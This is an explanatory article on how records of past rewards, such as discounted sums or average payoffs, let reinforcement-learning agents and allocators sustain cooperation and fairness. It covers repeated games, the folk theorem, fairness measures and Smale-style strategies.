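# Using records of past rewards to sustain fair play between learning agents

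## Why agents that see only the present cannot repay past conduct

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. When several agents share an environment, their interests often partly conflict. Each may do better by taking advantage of the others, although all would do better if none did. People in that position use memory to return favours and to stop dealing with those who cheated them. Designers can try for the same effect by giving each agent a record of the past, such as a running average of what every agent has earned, and letting it use that record to choose its actions.

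A central controller that decides for everyone and wants to share things evenly needs to know who has had what so far, and a record of past rewards supplies that. That use of records is fairly uncontroversial. A stronger claim is that when agents each pursue their own reward, seeing such a record makes fair conduct what each of them would choose anyway. The theory of repeated games explains why this can be true, and why it cannot be true when agents see nothing of the past.

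### Markov games, policies and equilibrium

The usual model is the Markov game, or stochastic game. At each step, every agent observes the environment's state, and all agents choose their actions simultaneously. Their combined actions in that state determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes this as the ordinary single-agent model with the single action replaced by a tuple of actions, one per agent, and the single reward replaced by a list of rewards.

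An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards normally counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps ahead has weight γ to the power t. A γ close to 1 describes a patient agent. One can also read γ as the chance that the game goes on for another step.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the present state, whereas a history-dependent policy may depend on every state and action so far. A lone agent in a fully observed environment loses nothing by using a Markov policy, since the state already contains everything that bears on its future rewards. Researchers have mostly used Markov policies with several agents too, but there the restriction is a disadvantage, because an agent's future rewards also depend on how the others will treat it, which may depend on what it did.

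A set of policies, one per agent, is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own return by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. An arrangement that forms part of an equilibrium is self-enforcing, meaning nobody has to police it, but it is not necessarily good, as the best-known example in the field shows.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each entry below gives the row agent's payoff, then the column agent's.

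| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent earns more by defecting whatever the other agent does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, and it gives each agent 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 3. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) adds another condition to its definition of a social dilemma, that twice the cooperative payoff exceeds the sum of the temptation and the sucker's payoff. Here 6 exceeds 5, so two agents who take turns exploiting each other average only 2.5 each, less than the 3 they would get by cooperating every round.

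Suppose the same two agents play forever with Markov policies. The game has a single state, so a Markov policy is one fixed choice, or one fixed set of odds, that the agent repeats in every round. What the row agent does today cannot change what the column agent does tomorrow, so each round stands alone, and defecting brings a higher reward in each. Garrido-Merchán states the general result that, in a repeated game, the equilibria in policies that ignore history are exactly those that play an equilibrium of the single round every time. Repeating the game therefore gives these agents no new reason to cooperate. Markov policies also ignore past conduct in games with many states. In *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013), "bygones" are really "bygones", meaning that the agents play on in the same way whenever play returns to the same state.

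The state does sometimes contain information about past conduct. If two agents fish in the same lake and one of them takes too much, the lake is emptier next season, and a Markov policy can respond to that. But it cannot treat the agent that overfished differently from the one that held back unless the state also contains information that distinguishes them.

### What memory makes possible

Suppose instead that both agents remember, and that each follows a rule known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, which with discounting comes to 3/(1 − γ). An agent that defects earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

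3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ), that is, when γ ≥ 1/2.

Garrido-Merchán calculates the values on both sides of the threshold. At γ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5.0 and defection about 5.67, so the agents defect. At γ = 0.6, cooperation is worth 7.5 and defection 6.5, so mutual cooperation holds without a referee. The threat of defection is credible because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by stopping. The agents have the same selfish goals as in the Markov case.

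The general result is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Informally, if a game repeats without end and the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any set of average payoffs that some pattern of play can achieve and that gives each player more than the others could hold them down to. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, trace the published result to Friedman in 1971, with extensions by Rubinstein in 1980 to equilibria whose threats stay credible after any history, and by Fudenberg and Maskin in 1986 to discounted payoffs. Players agree on a course of action, follow it for as long as the others do, and punish anyone who departs from it. The theorem requires patience because the threatened loss must outweigh what a player gains by cheating in the meantime, and an impatient player gives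 that later loss too little weight.

It does not need much memory. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), on firms whose pricing programs learn to keep prices high, cites a 2009 result by Barlo and co-authors: policies that depend only on the previous round can support any such payoff as an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. (The example is a reminder that the cooperation memory sustains may come at somebody else's expense. The firms' customers are not in the game.)

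With memory, fair play can be an equilibrium, but so can many exploitative outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma each agent can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so the theorem covers every feasible pair of average rewards in which both get more than 1. That includes (3, 3), but also (4.3, 1.01), in which one agent takes nearly all the gains and the other does barely better than under permanent mutual defection. Garrido-Merchán points out that saying two agents "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated game therefore tells us almost nothing.

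The results of many experiments on cooperation depend largely on the agents' memory and discount factor γ. An agent whose network keeps no memory can sustain only the single-round equilibrium, while an agent with one bit of memory can sustain cooperation. Finding defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 reflects the threshold of 1/2 and shows little about the training method.

### A favour and its repayment in two steps

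History makes a difference even in a finite game. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents and two steps.

At the first step only agent A's choice matters. A can do nothing, which gives both agents 0, or help, which gives A −0.1 and B 1. A fair coin then decides which of two states comes next, so the new state gives no information about A's choice. At the second step only B's choice matters. In either state B can give A 9 or nothing. B's own reward is 0 in one state and 10 in the other, whether or not B gives.

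Under Markov policies, B's choice can depend on the coin but not on whether A helped. Helping therefore lowers A's reward by 0.1 and brings it nothing, so A never helps, and B's expected return is always 5, half of 10. A's return depends on whether B gives. B is indifferent, so it may give in neither state, in one, or in both. The three possible pairs of expected returns, with A's first, are (0, 5), (4.5, 5) and (9, 5).

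With history-dependent policies, B can give A the 9 if it helped and nothing if it did not. A now gets 9 − 0.1 = 8.9 if it helps and 0 if it does not, so it helps. B collects the extra 1, and the returns are (8.9, 6). If B rewards help by giving in only one of the two states, A still helps, because it expects to gain 4.5 and lose only 0.1, and the returns are (4.4, 6). Lu and colleagues checked all the equilibria in which agents do not randomise and found these two pairs in addition to the three Markov ones.

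The example shows clearly that Markov policies cannot reach some equilibria, but it is a weaker illustration of mutual benefit. B gains from history, since no Markov equilibrium gives it more than 5 and the reciprocal ones give it 6. A's best return falls slightly, from 9.0 in a Markov equilibrium to 8.9 in a reciprocal one. A does best when B gives unconditionally, and A then has no reason to help B. History lets B make its giving conditional on A's help. The joint total rises from 14 to 14.9 because A's help gives B ten times what A loses by providing it.

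The result also depends on B losing nothing by repaying A. At the last step B has nothing to gain or lose, so it may as well keep its side of the bargain. If B lost even a hundredth of a point by giving A the 9, it would strictly prefer to give nothing at that step, whatever A had done. A would foresee this and not help, so the only equilibrium outcome would be (0, 5), even with perfect memory. In real settings an agent nearly always gives something up to repay, so it will do so only if refusing would lose it further dealings. The prospect of such dealings sustains cooperation in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and its absence in a known last round can unravel cooperation from the end backwards.

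### Writing the past into the state

Policies that depend on the entire history are awkward to learn. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes per round, so after ten rounds such a policy has to cover more than a million different histories. Most training methods also expect a Markov policy, which depends only on the current state.

A Markov policy can depend on anything in the state, so the designer can let agents repay past conduct by adding the relevant part of the past to the state. In the two-step game, one bit is enough, set to 1 if A helped and 0 if it did not. The second step then has four states instead of two, and "give if the bit is 1" is an ordinary Markov policy on them. Agents that look only at the present can now reach all five pairs of returns, because the present state includes what A did. The enlarged state is called the augmented state, and the added variable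 is called the record.

Grim trigger works the same way. Its record is a single bit for whether anyone has defected yet, and its policy is to cooperate at 0 and defect at 1. In principle, the record could be the full history. Garrido-Merchán shows that every repeated game in which players see each other's moves is a Markov game with the full history as its state, though the number of states grows too fast for this to be practical. Designers therefore record a summary, such as the last move, each agent's average reward, or a balance of virtual money like the one Lu and colleagues introduce.

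Once the record is part of the state, the standard tools of reinforcement learning apply again, at least against a partner whose policy stays fixed. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's previous move, is one such partner. An agent facing it needs to know only its own last move, so the problem has two states and a few lines of arithmetic solve it. Garrido-Merchán does so for γ = 0.6 and finds that the best reply is to alternate, defecting when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and cooperating when it is about to defect. Alternating is worth 7.81, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation and 6.5 for steady defection. Tit-for-tat punishes for only one round, which is too little to deter an agent this impatient. Cooperation becomes the best reply once γ reaches 2/3, compared with 1/2 for grim trigger. So even when the record is accurate and the partner responds to it faithfully, defection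 can still earn more if the partner's rule punishes too lightly for the agent's level of patience.

Adding a record of past rewards does not remove any of the old equilibria. If every other agent ignores the record, an agent gains nothing by paying attention to it, so permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the augmented prisoner's dilemma. Whether learning agents will reach a better equilibrium is a separate, empirical question.

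### Three meanings of "fair"

Because there are so many equilibria, researchers have to specify which ones count as fair. They define fairness in several ways, and the three that matter here all concern returns over a whole run of play, not rewards at each step. For example, when two agents take turns exploiting each other in the prisoner's dilemma, one gets 5 and the other gets 0 in every round, but their average rewards are equal.

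The simplest meaning of fairness is equal returns. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) calls this aim inequality minimisation, meaning that a policy should bring the agents' expected rewards as close together as possible. Taken alone, this is a weak standard, because permanent mutual defection, with a reward of 1 each, satisfies it as well as permanent cooperation does.

A different standard is to maximize the return of the worst-off agent. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this minimum-welfare measure to score its experiments. The measure ranks cooperation above mutual defection, with a score of 3 against 1, but it does not count the returns of better-off agents.

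Nash welfare is the product of the agents' returns, and it treats the outcome with the largest product as the fair one. Xu and colleagues use an equivalent form, the sum of the logarithms of the returns, and connect it to proportional fairness, an idea from telecommunications. An allocation is proportionally fair if the agents' percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less in any move away from it. A small percentage gain for a rich agent therefore cannot justify a large percentage loss for a poor one. The product is meaningful only when returns are positive, and a single zero return makes the whole product zero.

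All of these differ from the most common objective for groups of agents, which is to maximise the sum of returns. Xu and colleagues object to that objective using the example of a healthy person and a stranger who needs a kidney. The stranger would gain a life and the donor would lose less than that, so maximising the sum requires the donation, regardless of who bears the loss.

The five outcomes of the two-step game show how far the standards can diverge.

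| Returns (A, B) | Policies needed | Gap | Lower return | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5 | Markov | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4.5, 5 | Markov | 0.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 9.5 |
| 9, 5 | Markov | 4 | 5 | 45 | 14 |
| 4.4, 6 | History-dependent | 1.6 | 4.4 | 26.4 | 10.4 |
| 8.9, 6 | History-dependent | 2.9 | 6 | 53.4 | 14.9 |

Someone who wants equal returns should choose (4.5, 5), even though both agents would be better off at (8.9, 6). By both the worst-off standard and Nash welfare, (8.9, 6) is the better outcome, but Markov policies on the original state cannot reach it. The two standards can also rank outcomes differently. For example, (4, 4) is better than (10, 3.5) by the worst-off standard but worse by Nash welfare, which is the product of the returns (16 against 35).

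Fairness measures also differ in how much they depend on the units of reward, which for learning agents are often a designer's arbitrary choice. Multiplying all of B's rewards by ten leaves the game strategically the same, with the same equilibria. Nash welfare is still highest when A helps and B always repays, but the outcome in which B gives and A never helps now has both the smallest gap between the agents' returns and the highest minimum return. A designer who wants equal returns, or the best result for the worst-off agent, must first decide that a point of one agent's reward is comparable to a point of another's.

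## Choosing how much of the past to record

The safest choice is to record everything. In history-based reinforcement learning, the state is the agent's full history of observations, actions and rewards, so it includes any past event the agent saw that affects its reward or its partners' behaviour.

The drawback is that the agent never meets the same state twice. A learning program finds out how good an action is by trying it repeatedly in the same situation, but every step lengthens the history and makes the situation new. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially, and it grows faster with more agents. If ten agents each choose between two actions, there are more than a billion possible histories after three rounds.

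*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) maps histories to a small set of states, so that the agent treats many different pasts as the same situation. A mapping that is too coarse lumps together pasts that call for different actions, but *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that fine distinctions slow learning, because the agent has too many combinations of state and action to try. Which distinctions are worth keeping depends on why the agent needs the past.

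### What an agent needs the past for

A lone agent may need its history to work out something hidden. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a sensor that reports which of two rooms contains an object and is right 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, one reading of "left" raises the probability of the left room to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. The agent can then discard the readings and keep only the probability, which contains all the information they gave about the object's location.

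A lone agent may also have a goal that depends on the past. Someone handing out sweets equally among three children needs to know who has already had some, even if all the children and sweets are in view.

In a game, history matters even if everything is visible and nobody's reward depends on earlier rounds, because the other agents respond to it. Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma comes entirely from this response. Without other agents, the effect disappears. Garrido-Merchán notes that in a repeated game with one player, the best policy is to pick the action with the highest reward every time. For example, an agent that can have 3 or 5 in each round takes 5, regardless of its earlier choices.

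### Shorter substitutes for the whole history

The simplest substitute is a window, which keeps only the last few rounds. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, lists it alongside probabilities of hidden facts, recurrent networks and external memory that a network can read and write. Windows work in small problems but soon need a lot of storage. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from step to step and learns what to put in them. Such networks are the most popular solution, although they have difficulty learning connections between events far apart.

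A designer can also choose a summary by hand, such as each agent's average reward. In games, unlike in one-agent problems, this has the advantage that all agents can compute the same running average and respond to it. The numbers inside a recurrent network are private to one agent, and another agent's network may store something quite different.

Averages can also be surprisingly good memories. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, studied a fading average z of everything an agent has observed. After each new observation y, the agent updates it by

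z ← λz + (1 − λ)y,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old observations fade. Each observation is a list of numbers with a 1 in the position for what the agent saw and 0 elsewhere. Eberhard and colleagues proved that if λ is a fraction such as 9/10, two different finite histories never give the same average. In principle, one could recover the entire past from it.

In practice, the distant past is very hard to recover from the average. If two histories agree over their last m steps, their averages differ by at most λ^m of the greatest possible difference. With λ = 0.9 and m = 50, that is about half of one per cent. To respond differently to the two histories, a policy would have to produce very different outputs from almost identical inputs, which is hard for neural networks to learn.

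A window shows recent events clearly, but the number of possible windows grows exponentially with the window's length. In one experiment by Eberhard and colleagues, the agent could make 11 different observations, so a simple method needed 11 weights for the fading average and 14,641 for a four-step window. In another, the agent saw a coloured tile at the start of a corridor and had to choose the matching tile at the far end. In long corridors, agents given the current observation and a slowly fading average succeeded more often than agents given a window covering the whole corridor, over 50 runs of each. An average suits this task because the agent has little to remember besides the first tile. If the order of recent moves matters, a short window may be better.

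Plain averages, which weight all rounds equally, discard information. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 each, the same as two agents who both cooperate in three rounds out of four and both defect in the fourth. No rule based only on the two averages can tell these pairs apart.

### When a summary loses nothing

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives two conditions under which an agent can replace its history with a summary without loss in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a one-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden. Given the agent's next action, the summary must be as good as the full history for predicting both the reward and the summary's own next value. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) states as a theorem that, when both conditions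 hold, the problem is equivalent to a fully visible one with the summary as its state, so the ordinary methods apply and the best achievable return is the same.

It is easy to overlook the requirement that a summary, together with the latest round, determine its own next value. Suppose the record is one bit, set to 1 if a partner has defected in the last three rounds. If the bit is 1 and the partner now cooperates, whether it should stay at 1 depends on whether the most recent defection was one, two or three rounds ago, which the bit does not show. A countdown that restarts at 3 after each defection keeps this information. One bit is enough for grim trigger, because it stays at 1 permanently once anyone has defected.

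The full history always meets the conditions. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) adds that a smaller summary that also meets them is not necessarily the only one or the smallest. Designers can often choose one that people can understand and check.

With several agents, what an agent needs to remember depends on what the others respond to. Garrido-Merchán considers partners that are finite-state machines, each with k internal states. To play its best reply, an agent needs to track only those states. With n agents, there are at most k to the power n − 1 combinations of them. For four partners with two internal states each, that is at most 16 combinations, however long the game has lasted.

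The same reasoning helps in designing a shared record. Suppose all the other agents choose their actions from the current state and the record alone, and the next record depends only on the current one and what has just happened. The remaining agent then faces a single-agent problem on the augmented state. A longer private memory would not increase the reward it can achieve, so a designer who wants to know whether an agent can benefit from cheating need only consider policies that use the record. This holds while the others' policies stay fixed. If they are still learning, their response to a given record may change in ways the record does not capture.

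If no small summary meets the conditions exactly, a designer can accept some error. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) describes this as a trade-off between the error from compression and the computing time it saves. Its method compresses only the information all agents have in common. The paper also identifies kinds of common information for which no compression with a guaranteed limit on the error makes the problem fundamentally easier.

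### Totals, averages and discounted sums

Rewards are the natural thing to record for fairness. Let u be an agent's latest reward, between 0 and some maximum u_max, and let Z be the agent's record, a single number that the designer can update in several ways.

| Record | Update | Range | Weight of the latest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | Z ← Z + u | Grows with the number of steps | 1 |
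| Plain average | Z ← ((t − 1)Z + u)/t | 0 to u_max, but needs the step number t | 1/t |
| Discounted sum | Z ← γ_p Z + u | 0 to u_max/(1 − γ_p) | 1 |
| Discounted average | Z ← (γ_p d Z + u)/(γ_p d + 1), then d ← γ_p d + 1 | 0 to u_max, and d stays below 1/(1 − γ_p) | Falls towards 1 − γ_p |

The running total has no upper limit. An agent that earns 1 at every step has a total of 100 after 100 steps and 10,000 after 10,000, so a policy that has learned to handle totals around 100 keeps receiving larger totals it was not trained on.

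Dividing the total reward by the number of steps keeps the record small, but the current average and the new reward are then not enough to determine the next average. For example, if an agent with an average of 0.5 receives a reward of 1, its average rises to 0.55 after 9 earlier steps but only to 0.5005 after 999. Adding the step number to the state solves this, but the step number also grows without limit.

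Past-discounting avoids both problems. The factor γ_p lies between 0 and 1, and the p distinguishes it from γ, which weights future rewards. At every step the old record shrinks by this factor before the new reward goes in. The latest reward therefore counts in full, the one before it counts γ_p, the one before that γ_p squared, and so on. Even an agent that always earns the maximum cannot exceed

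u_max(1 + γ_p + γ_p² + …) = u_max/(1 − γ_p).

With u_max = 1 and γ_p = 0.9, the record of an agent that receives the maximum reward at every step goes 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 and so on, approaching 10 but never exceeding it. With γ_p = 0.99, the limit is 100. The next value of the discounted sum depends only on the present value and the new reward.

The discounted average needs one more number, d, the total weight of the steps so far. It starts at 0 and soon settles close to 1/(1 − γ_p). From then on, the update is practically γ_p Z + (1 − γ_p)u, the fading average of Eberhard and colleagues applied to rewards.

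Designers can build more elaborate records on the same principle, for instance by giving each agent a fast and a slow memory, or by feeding one agent's record into another's. If each step multiplies the list of records by a fixed matrix and then adds the new rewards, the records stay bounded for every bounded stream of rewards exactly when all the matrix's eigenvalues have magnitude less than 1. A running total multiplies the old record by 1, so it can grow without bound.

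Past-discounting stops the number of possible states from growing with time, but that number still grows with the number of agents. Suppose a designer divides each discounted sum into steps of 0.1 in order to store the policy as a table. At γ_p = 0.9, there are about 100 levels per agent, however long the game lasts. Ten agents have 100 to the tenth power combinations, which is far too many for any table, so the designer needs a neural network or a cruder summary.

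Rounding can also stop a record from fading. At γ_p = 0.99, a record of 4 with no new reward should fall to 3.96. If the program rounds to the nearest 0.1 and stores the result, the record goes back to 4 every time. It is better to store the exact value and round only when looking up the action.

### How long a discounted record lasts

The half-life of a recorded reward helps in choosing γ_p. It is the number of steps after which the reward counts half as much as it did when new, and it equals ln(1/2)/ln(γ_p). The half-life is 6.6 steps for γ_p = 0.9 and 69 steps for γ_p = 0.99.

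The effective window is 1/(1 − γ_p), the sum of all the weights. It is 10 steps at γ_p = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ_p = 0.99, so the record has the same total weight as a plain sum over that many recent steps. Rewards from before the window still count. The last m steps carry a share 1 − γ_p^m of the total weight, so at γ_p = 0.9 the last 10 steps carry only 65% of it, and reaching 90% takes 22 steps. A designer who wants the last 50 steps to carry 95% of the weight can solve 1 − γ_p^50 = 0.95, which gives γ_p ≈ 0.94.

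The right length depends on how often the good becomes available. If agents share a road junction and someone has to wait every few seconds, a half-life of seven steps may be enough. If a valuable opportunity arises only once in 500 steps, then even at γ_p = 0.99 the last winner's gain has shrunk to 0.7% of its original weight by the next opportunity. The record then shows practically nothing about who won, so the same agent can win again.

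### The latecomer problem

A long memory causes problems when agents join at different times. Suppose ten agents share a resource, and a controller gives one unit per step to whoever has the lowest record. After 1,000 steps, each agent has received 100 units. If an eleventh agent then joins with a record of zero, it receives every unit for the next 100 steps, and the other ten receive nothing.

If the record is a running total, the newcomer gets every unit for the next 100 steps, and the others get nothing until it has caught up. If it had arrived after 10,000 steps, it would have got everything for 1,000 steps. The longer the system has been running when an agent arrives, the longer the existing agents go without any units.

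With a discounted sum, the other agents' records are far lower than their lifetime totals. At γ_p = 0.99, they are about 10 each when the newcomer arrives, and they shrink while it is being served. The newcomer gets the first ten units and then joins the rotation. At γ_p = 0.9, it gets one unit before joining. These figures are the same whether the system has been running for 1,000 steps or 10,000.

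Whether this is an improvement depends on why the newcomer had nothing. If it was absent, it has little claim to a share of what the others received before it came. But it may have been present all along and lost about ninety units because a fault shut it out for 1,000 steps. The running total would then compensate it in full, while the discounted sum would give it only ten units. Reward records alone can't distinguish these cases, because they would be identical in both.

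The controller can also address the latecomer problem by starting a newcomer at the average of the existing records, or by dividing each agent's total by the number of steps since that agent joined. Both methods keep the record of old inequalities. They also need a reliable arrival date for each agent, because otherwise one that has received a lot can leave and return under another name with a new record.

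### Training a controller on each kind of record

The paper that proposed past-discounting for fairness tests whether the choice of record affects learning. At each step of its simulation, a central allocator chose two of ten agents to receive one indivisible resource each, which gave it 45 possible pairs to choose from. An agent's need, drawn at random, determined how much it gained from a resource. Eight agents had needs between 0 and 1, and the other two had needs between 0.8 and 1, so an allocator that maximized only total gain would serve those two nearly every time.

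The allocator received the current needs and a record for each agent. Nine tenths of its reward came from the change in a fairness measure computed on the records, and one tenth from the gains it delivered at that step. The researchers used two measures, the worst-off agent's record and the logarithmic form of Nash welfare. They trained allocators on episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, keeping the total at 1 million training steps, and ran every configuration ten times. They compared results using each agent's true, undiscounted total over the whole episode, regardless of which record the allocator had received.

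Allocators with no memory served the advantaged pair and produced high inequality throughout. Allocators with running totals, which the researchers call perfect recall, did well on episodes of up to 500 steps but worse on longer ones, and at 10,000 steps they were no fairer than allocators with no memory. Allocators with discounted sums learned to share fairly at every length.

The best discount depended on the fairness measure. A γ_p of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but the allocator needed 0.99 for the worst-off measure, which provides feedback less often because it changes only when something affects the worst-off agent. A γ_p of 0.99 worked well for both. At 0.999, which gives an effective window of 1,000 steps, results were close to those for running totals on episodes up to about 1,000 steps long and better on longer ones.

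Plain averages also failed on long episodes. Once an average covers thousands of steps, a single allocation barely changes it, so the allocator gets almost no feedback about fairness for most of the episode.

A record with a memory of 10 or 100 steps produced equal totals over 10,000 steps because the same two agents had the advantage throughout. If every stretch of 100 steps is roughly even, the whole run is too. But if one group is ahead for the first half of a long run, for reasons the controller cannot correct at the time, a short record would not compensate the other group in the second half.

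The result also reflects how hard it is to learn from each kind of record, more than what the record contains. A running total includes everything needed for equal lifetime shares, and a hand-written rule that serves the two agents with the lowest totals would be fair for episodes of any length without training. Some of the poorly performing allocators were still improving when training stopped. With episodes of 10,000 steps, the million training steps allowed only 100 episodes, which was enough for the allocators with discounted records to learn but not for those with running totals.

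### Fairness along the way

Equal final totals are not always enough to make an allocation fair. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 a month. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses either way, but under the first plan A has all of its doses after two months and B has none.

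They call fairness of this kind non-Markovian because one cannot judge it from the present state and the latest action alone. They also distinguish between judging it at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, or whenever some event occurs, such as the delivery of another million doses. Each choice requires its own memory. For example, to judge fairness every 30 steps, a controller needs a record of who has received what and a counter that goes from 0 to 29 and starts again.

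Alamdari and colleagues prove exactly when a finite memory can track how well everyone has done. The measure of how well they have done must take only finitely many values, and a machine with a fixed number of internal states must be able to compute the current value by reading events one at a time. Running totals fail the first condition. A record of which of two customers has received more has only three possible values, but it fails the second condition because one customer's lead can grow beyond what a fixed memory can count. In practice, runs end, so a memory that can handle the longest run is enough.

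In one experiment, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps and a server decides which of five customers gets it. Each customer is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut given to an absent customer goes to waste. At each step, the server's reward is the logarithmic Nash welfare of the doughnuts handed out so far, or zero if it wastes that step's doughnut.

The experiments compared several kinds of memory. One kept the full count for each customer. Another subtracted the lowest count from all of them, which keeps only the differences. A third reset the counts to zero whenever they were all equal, and a fourth used a recurrent network that had to learn what to remember. FairQCM used the full counts but trained on them differently. Because the rule for updating the counts is known, the program can take one real event and calculate what would have happened if the counts had been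 different. For example, when it serves a customer who has had three doughnuts, it can also learn about serving one who has had four. FairQCM added up to 32 of these hypothetical experiences per step and reached higher Nash welfare than the other learned policies over ten runs.

FairQCM and the ordinary full-count method used the same record, so the difference between them came from training. The main drawback of a large record is that agents need more experience to learn with it. A designer who knows how the record is updated can reduce that need without discarding information.

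The memory of differences fails the test for a lossless summary because it does not contain enough information to predict the reward. A customer's first doughnut adds 0.69 to the logarithmic welfare measure and the hundred-and-first adds about 0.01, and the differences alone do not show which of these applies. They do show who is furthest behind, so a server could still use them to choose the right customer.

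### One controller is not a group of self-interested agents

In each experiment, a single program made all the decisions. The ten agents in the allocation problem had needs, which the allocator saw accurately, but they took no actions. The server's treatment of the five customers did not affect how likely they were to come to the counter. Nobody could exaggerate a need, retaliate or take a doughnut without asking.

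The experiments therefore show that a controller needs memory to be fair over time, and that some kinds of record are much easier to learn from than others. They provide no evidence that selfish agents would behave fairly if they could see the same records, because the researchers had built fairness into the controller's reward. If the customers in the doughnut shop served themselves, and a list on the wall showed how many each had eaten, a customer who cared only about doughnuts would still take another, unless the others treated greedy customers worse in some way that mattered.

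When agents respond to each other's records, the length of memory can also limit how long a penalty lasts. Tit-for-tat, which responds only to the previous round, needs more patient agents to sustain cooperation than grim trigger, which never stops punishing a defection. A controller with a shorter memory overlooks older inequalities. Among self-interested agents, a shorter memory may also reduce the penalty for cheating. However, if the record tracks payoffs, punishment lowers it and can keep it low long after the original offence has faded. How forgiving the agents are then depends on the rule they apply to the record, such as one based on their average payoffs.

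## Writing a rule that makes fair play the best reply

A record of average payoffs changes incentives only if some agent acts on it. Smale (1980), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Dynamical Systems Associated to Non-Cooperative Games*, suggested a simple rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Before each round, a player chooses whether to cooperate or defect based only on both players' average payoffs so far. Most later research studied rules that respond to the previous round instead. Akin (2017), in *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, returned to Smale's idea, gave it a simple geometric form and compared the two kinds of rule.

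### Dividing the averages with a line

The user is the agent that follows the rule, and the opponent is the other agent. The point (x, y) represents the user's average payoff, x, and the opponent's, y. A single round gives one of four points: (3, 3) if both cooperate, (0, 5) if only the user does, (5, 0) if only the opponent does, and (1, 1) if neither does. The average payoffs always lie within the four-sided figure with these corners.

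The next round's result is (3, 3) or (0, 5) if the user cooperates, and (5, 0) or (1, 1) if it defects. A separation line is a line with the first two points on or above it and the other two on or below it.

Under a simple Smale plan, the user defects when the averages lie above a separation line, where the opponent has done comparatively well, and cooperates when they lie below it. Akin calls these regions the defection zone and the cooperation zone, and leaves open what the user does on the line. In the examples here, the user cooperates on the line and in the first round. Smale plans in general can have zones of any shape, or a probability of cooperating at each point.

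The line through (3, 3) with slope 1/2 is y = 1.5 + x/2. A user whose own average is 2 tolerates an opponent's average of up to 2.5, which is 0.5 higher. If its own average is 2.9, it tolerates up to 2.95, which is only 0.05 higher.

### Why the averages must approach the line

Let L = y − 1.5 − x/2, the height of the point (x, y) above the line. L is 0 for mutual cooperation, 3.5 when the opponent exploits the user, −1 for mutual defection and −4 when the user exploits the opponent. The balance, B, is the sum of L over all rounds so far. After N rounds, B/N equals L at the average payoffs, so the averages lie above the line exactly when B is positive.

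The user therefore defects if B is positive and cooperates otherwise. Defecting lowers B by 1 or 4, while cooperating leaves it unchanged or raises it by 3.5. If B starts at 0, it stays between −3.5 and 3.5. Dividing by N shows that the averages are at most 3.5/N above or below the line, which is 0.035 after 100 rounds and 0.0035 after 1,000.

This argument holds for any opponent, even one that remembers every round and knows the user's plan in advance. Akin proves the same result for every separation line, and for a user that adopts the plan late. If the user adopts it at round N*, the distance is at most MN*/N, where M is the largest size of L in the figure (4 in this example), so the effect of earlier rounds on the averages fades in proportion to 1/N.

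Behrstock, Benaïm and Hirsch (2015), in *Smale Strategies for Network Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, treat this as a case of approachability, David Blackwell's 1956 theory of when one player can steer a list of average payoffs towards a chosen set, whatever the others do. Smale had assumed that both players remember only the averages, but this framework doesn't require any limit on the opponent's memory.

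The balance, B, is also a compact record that contains everything the user needs to follow the plan. The user doesn't have to track two averages, which need the round number to update. B takes only 15 values, from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5, and its next value depends only on its current value and the latest round.

### What the opponent can earn

Suppose the opponent always defects. The user cooperates once, defects four times, cooperates once more and defects three times. That brings B back to 0, and the nine-round cycle repeats. In each cycle the opponent gets 5 twice and 1 seven times, an average of 17/9, or about 1.89. The user gets 0 twice and 1 seven times, an average of about 0.78.

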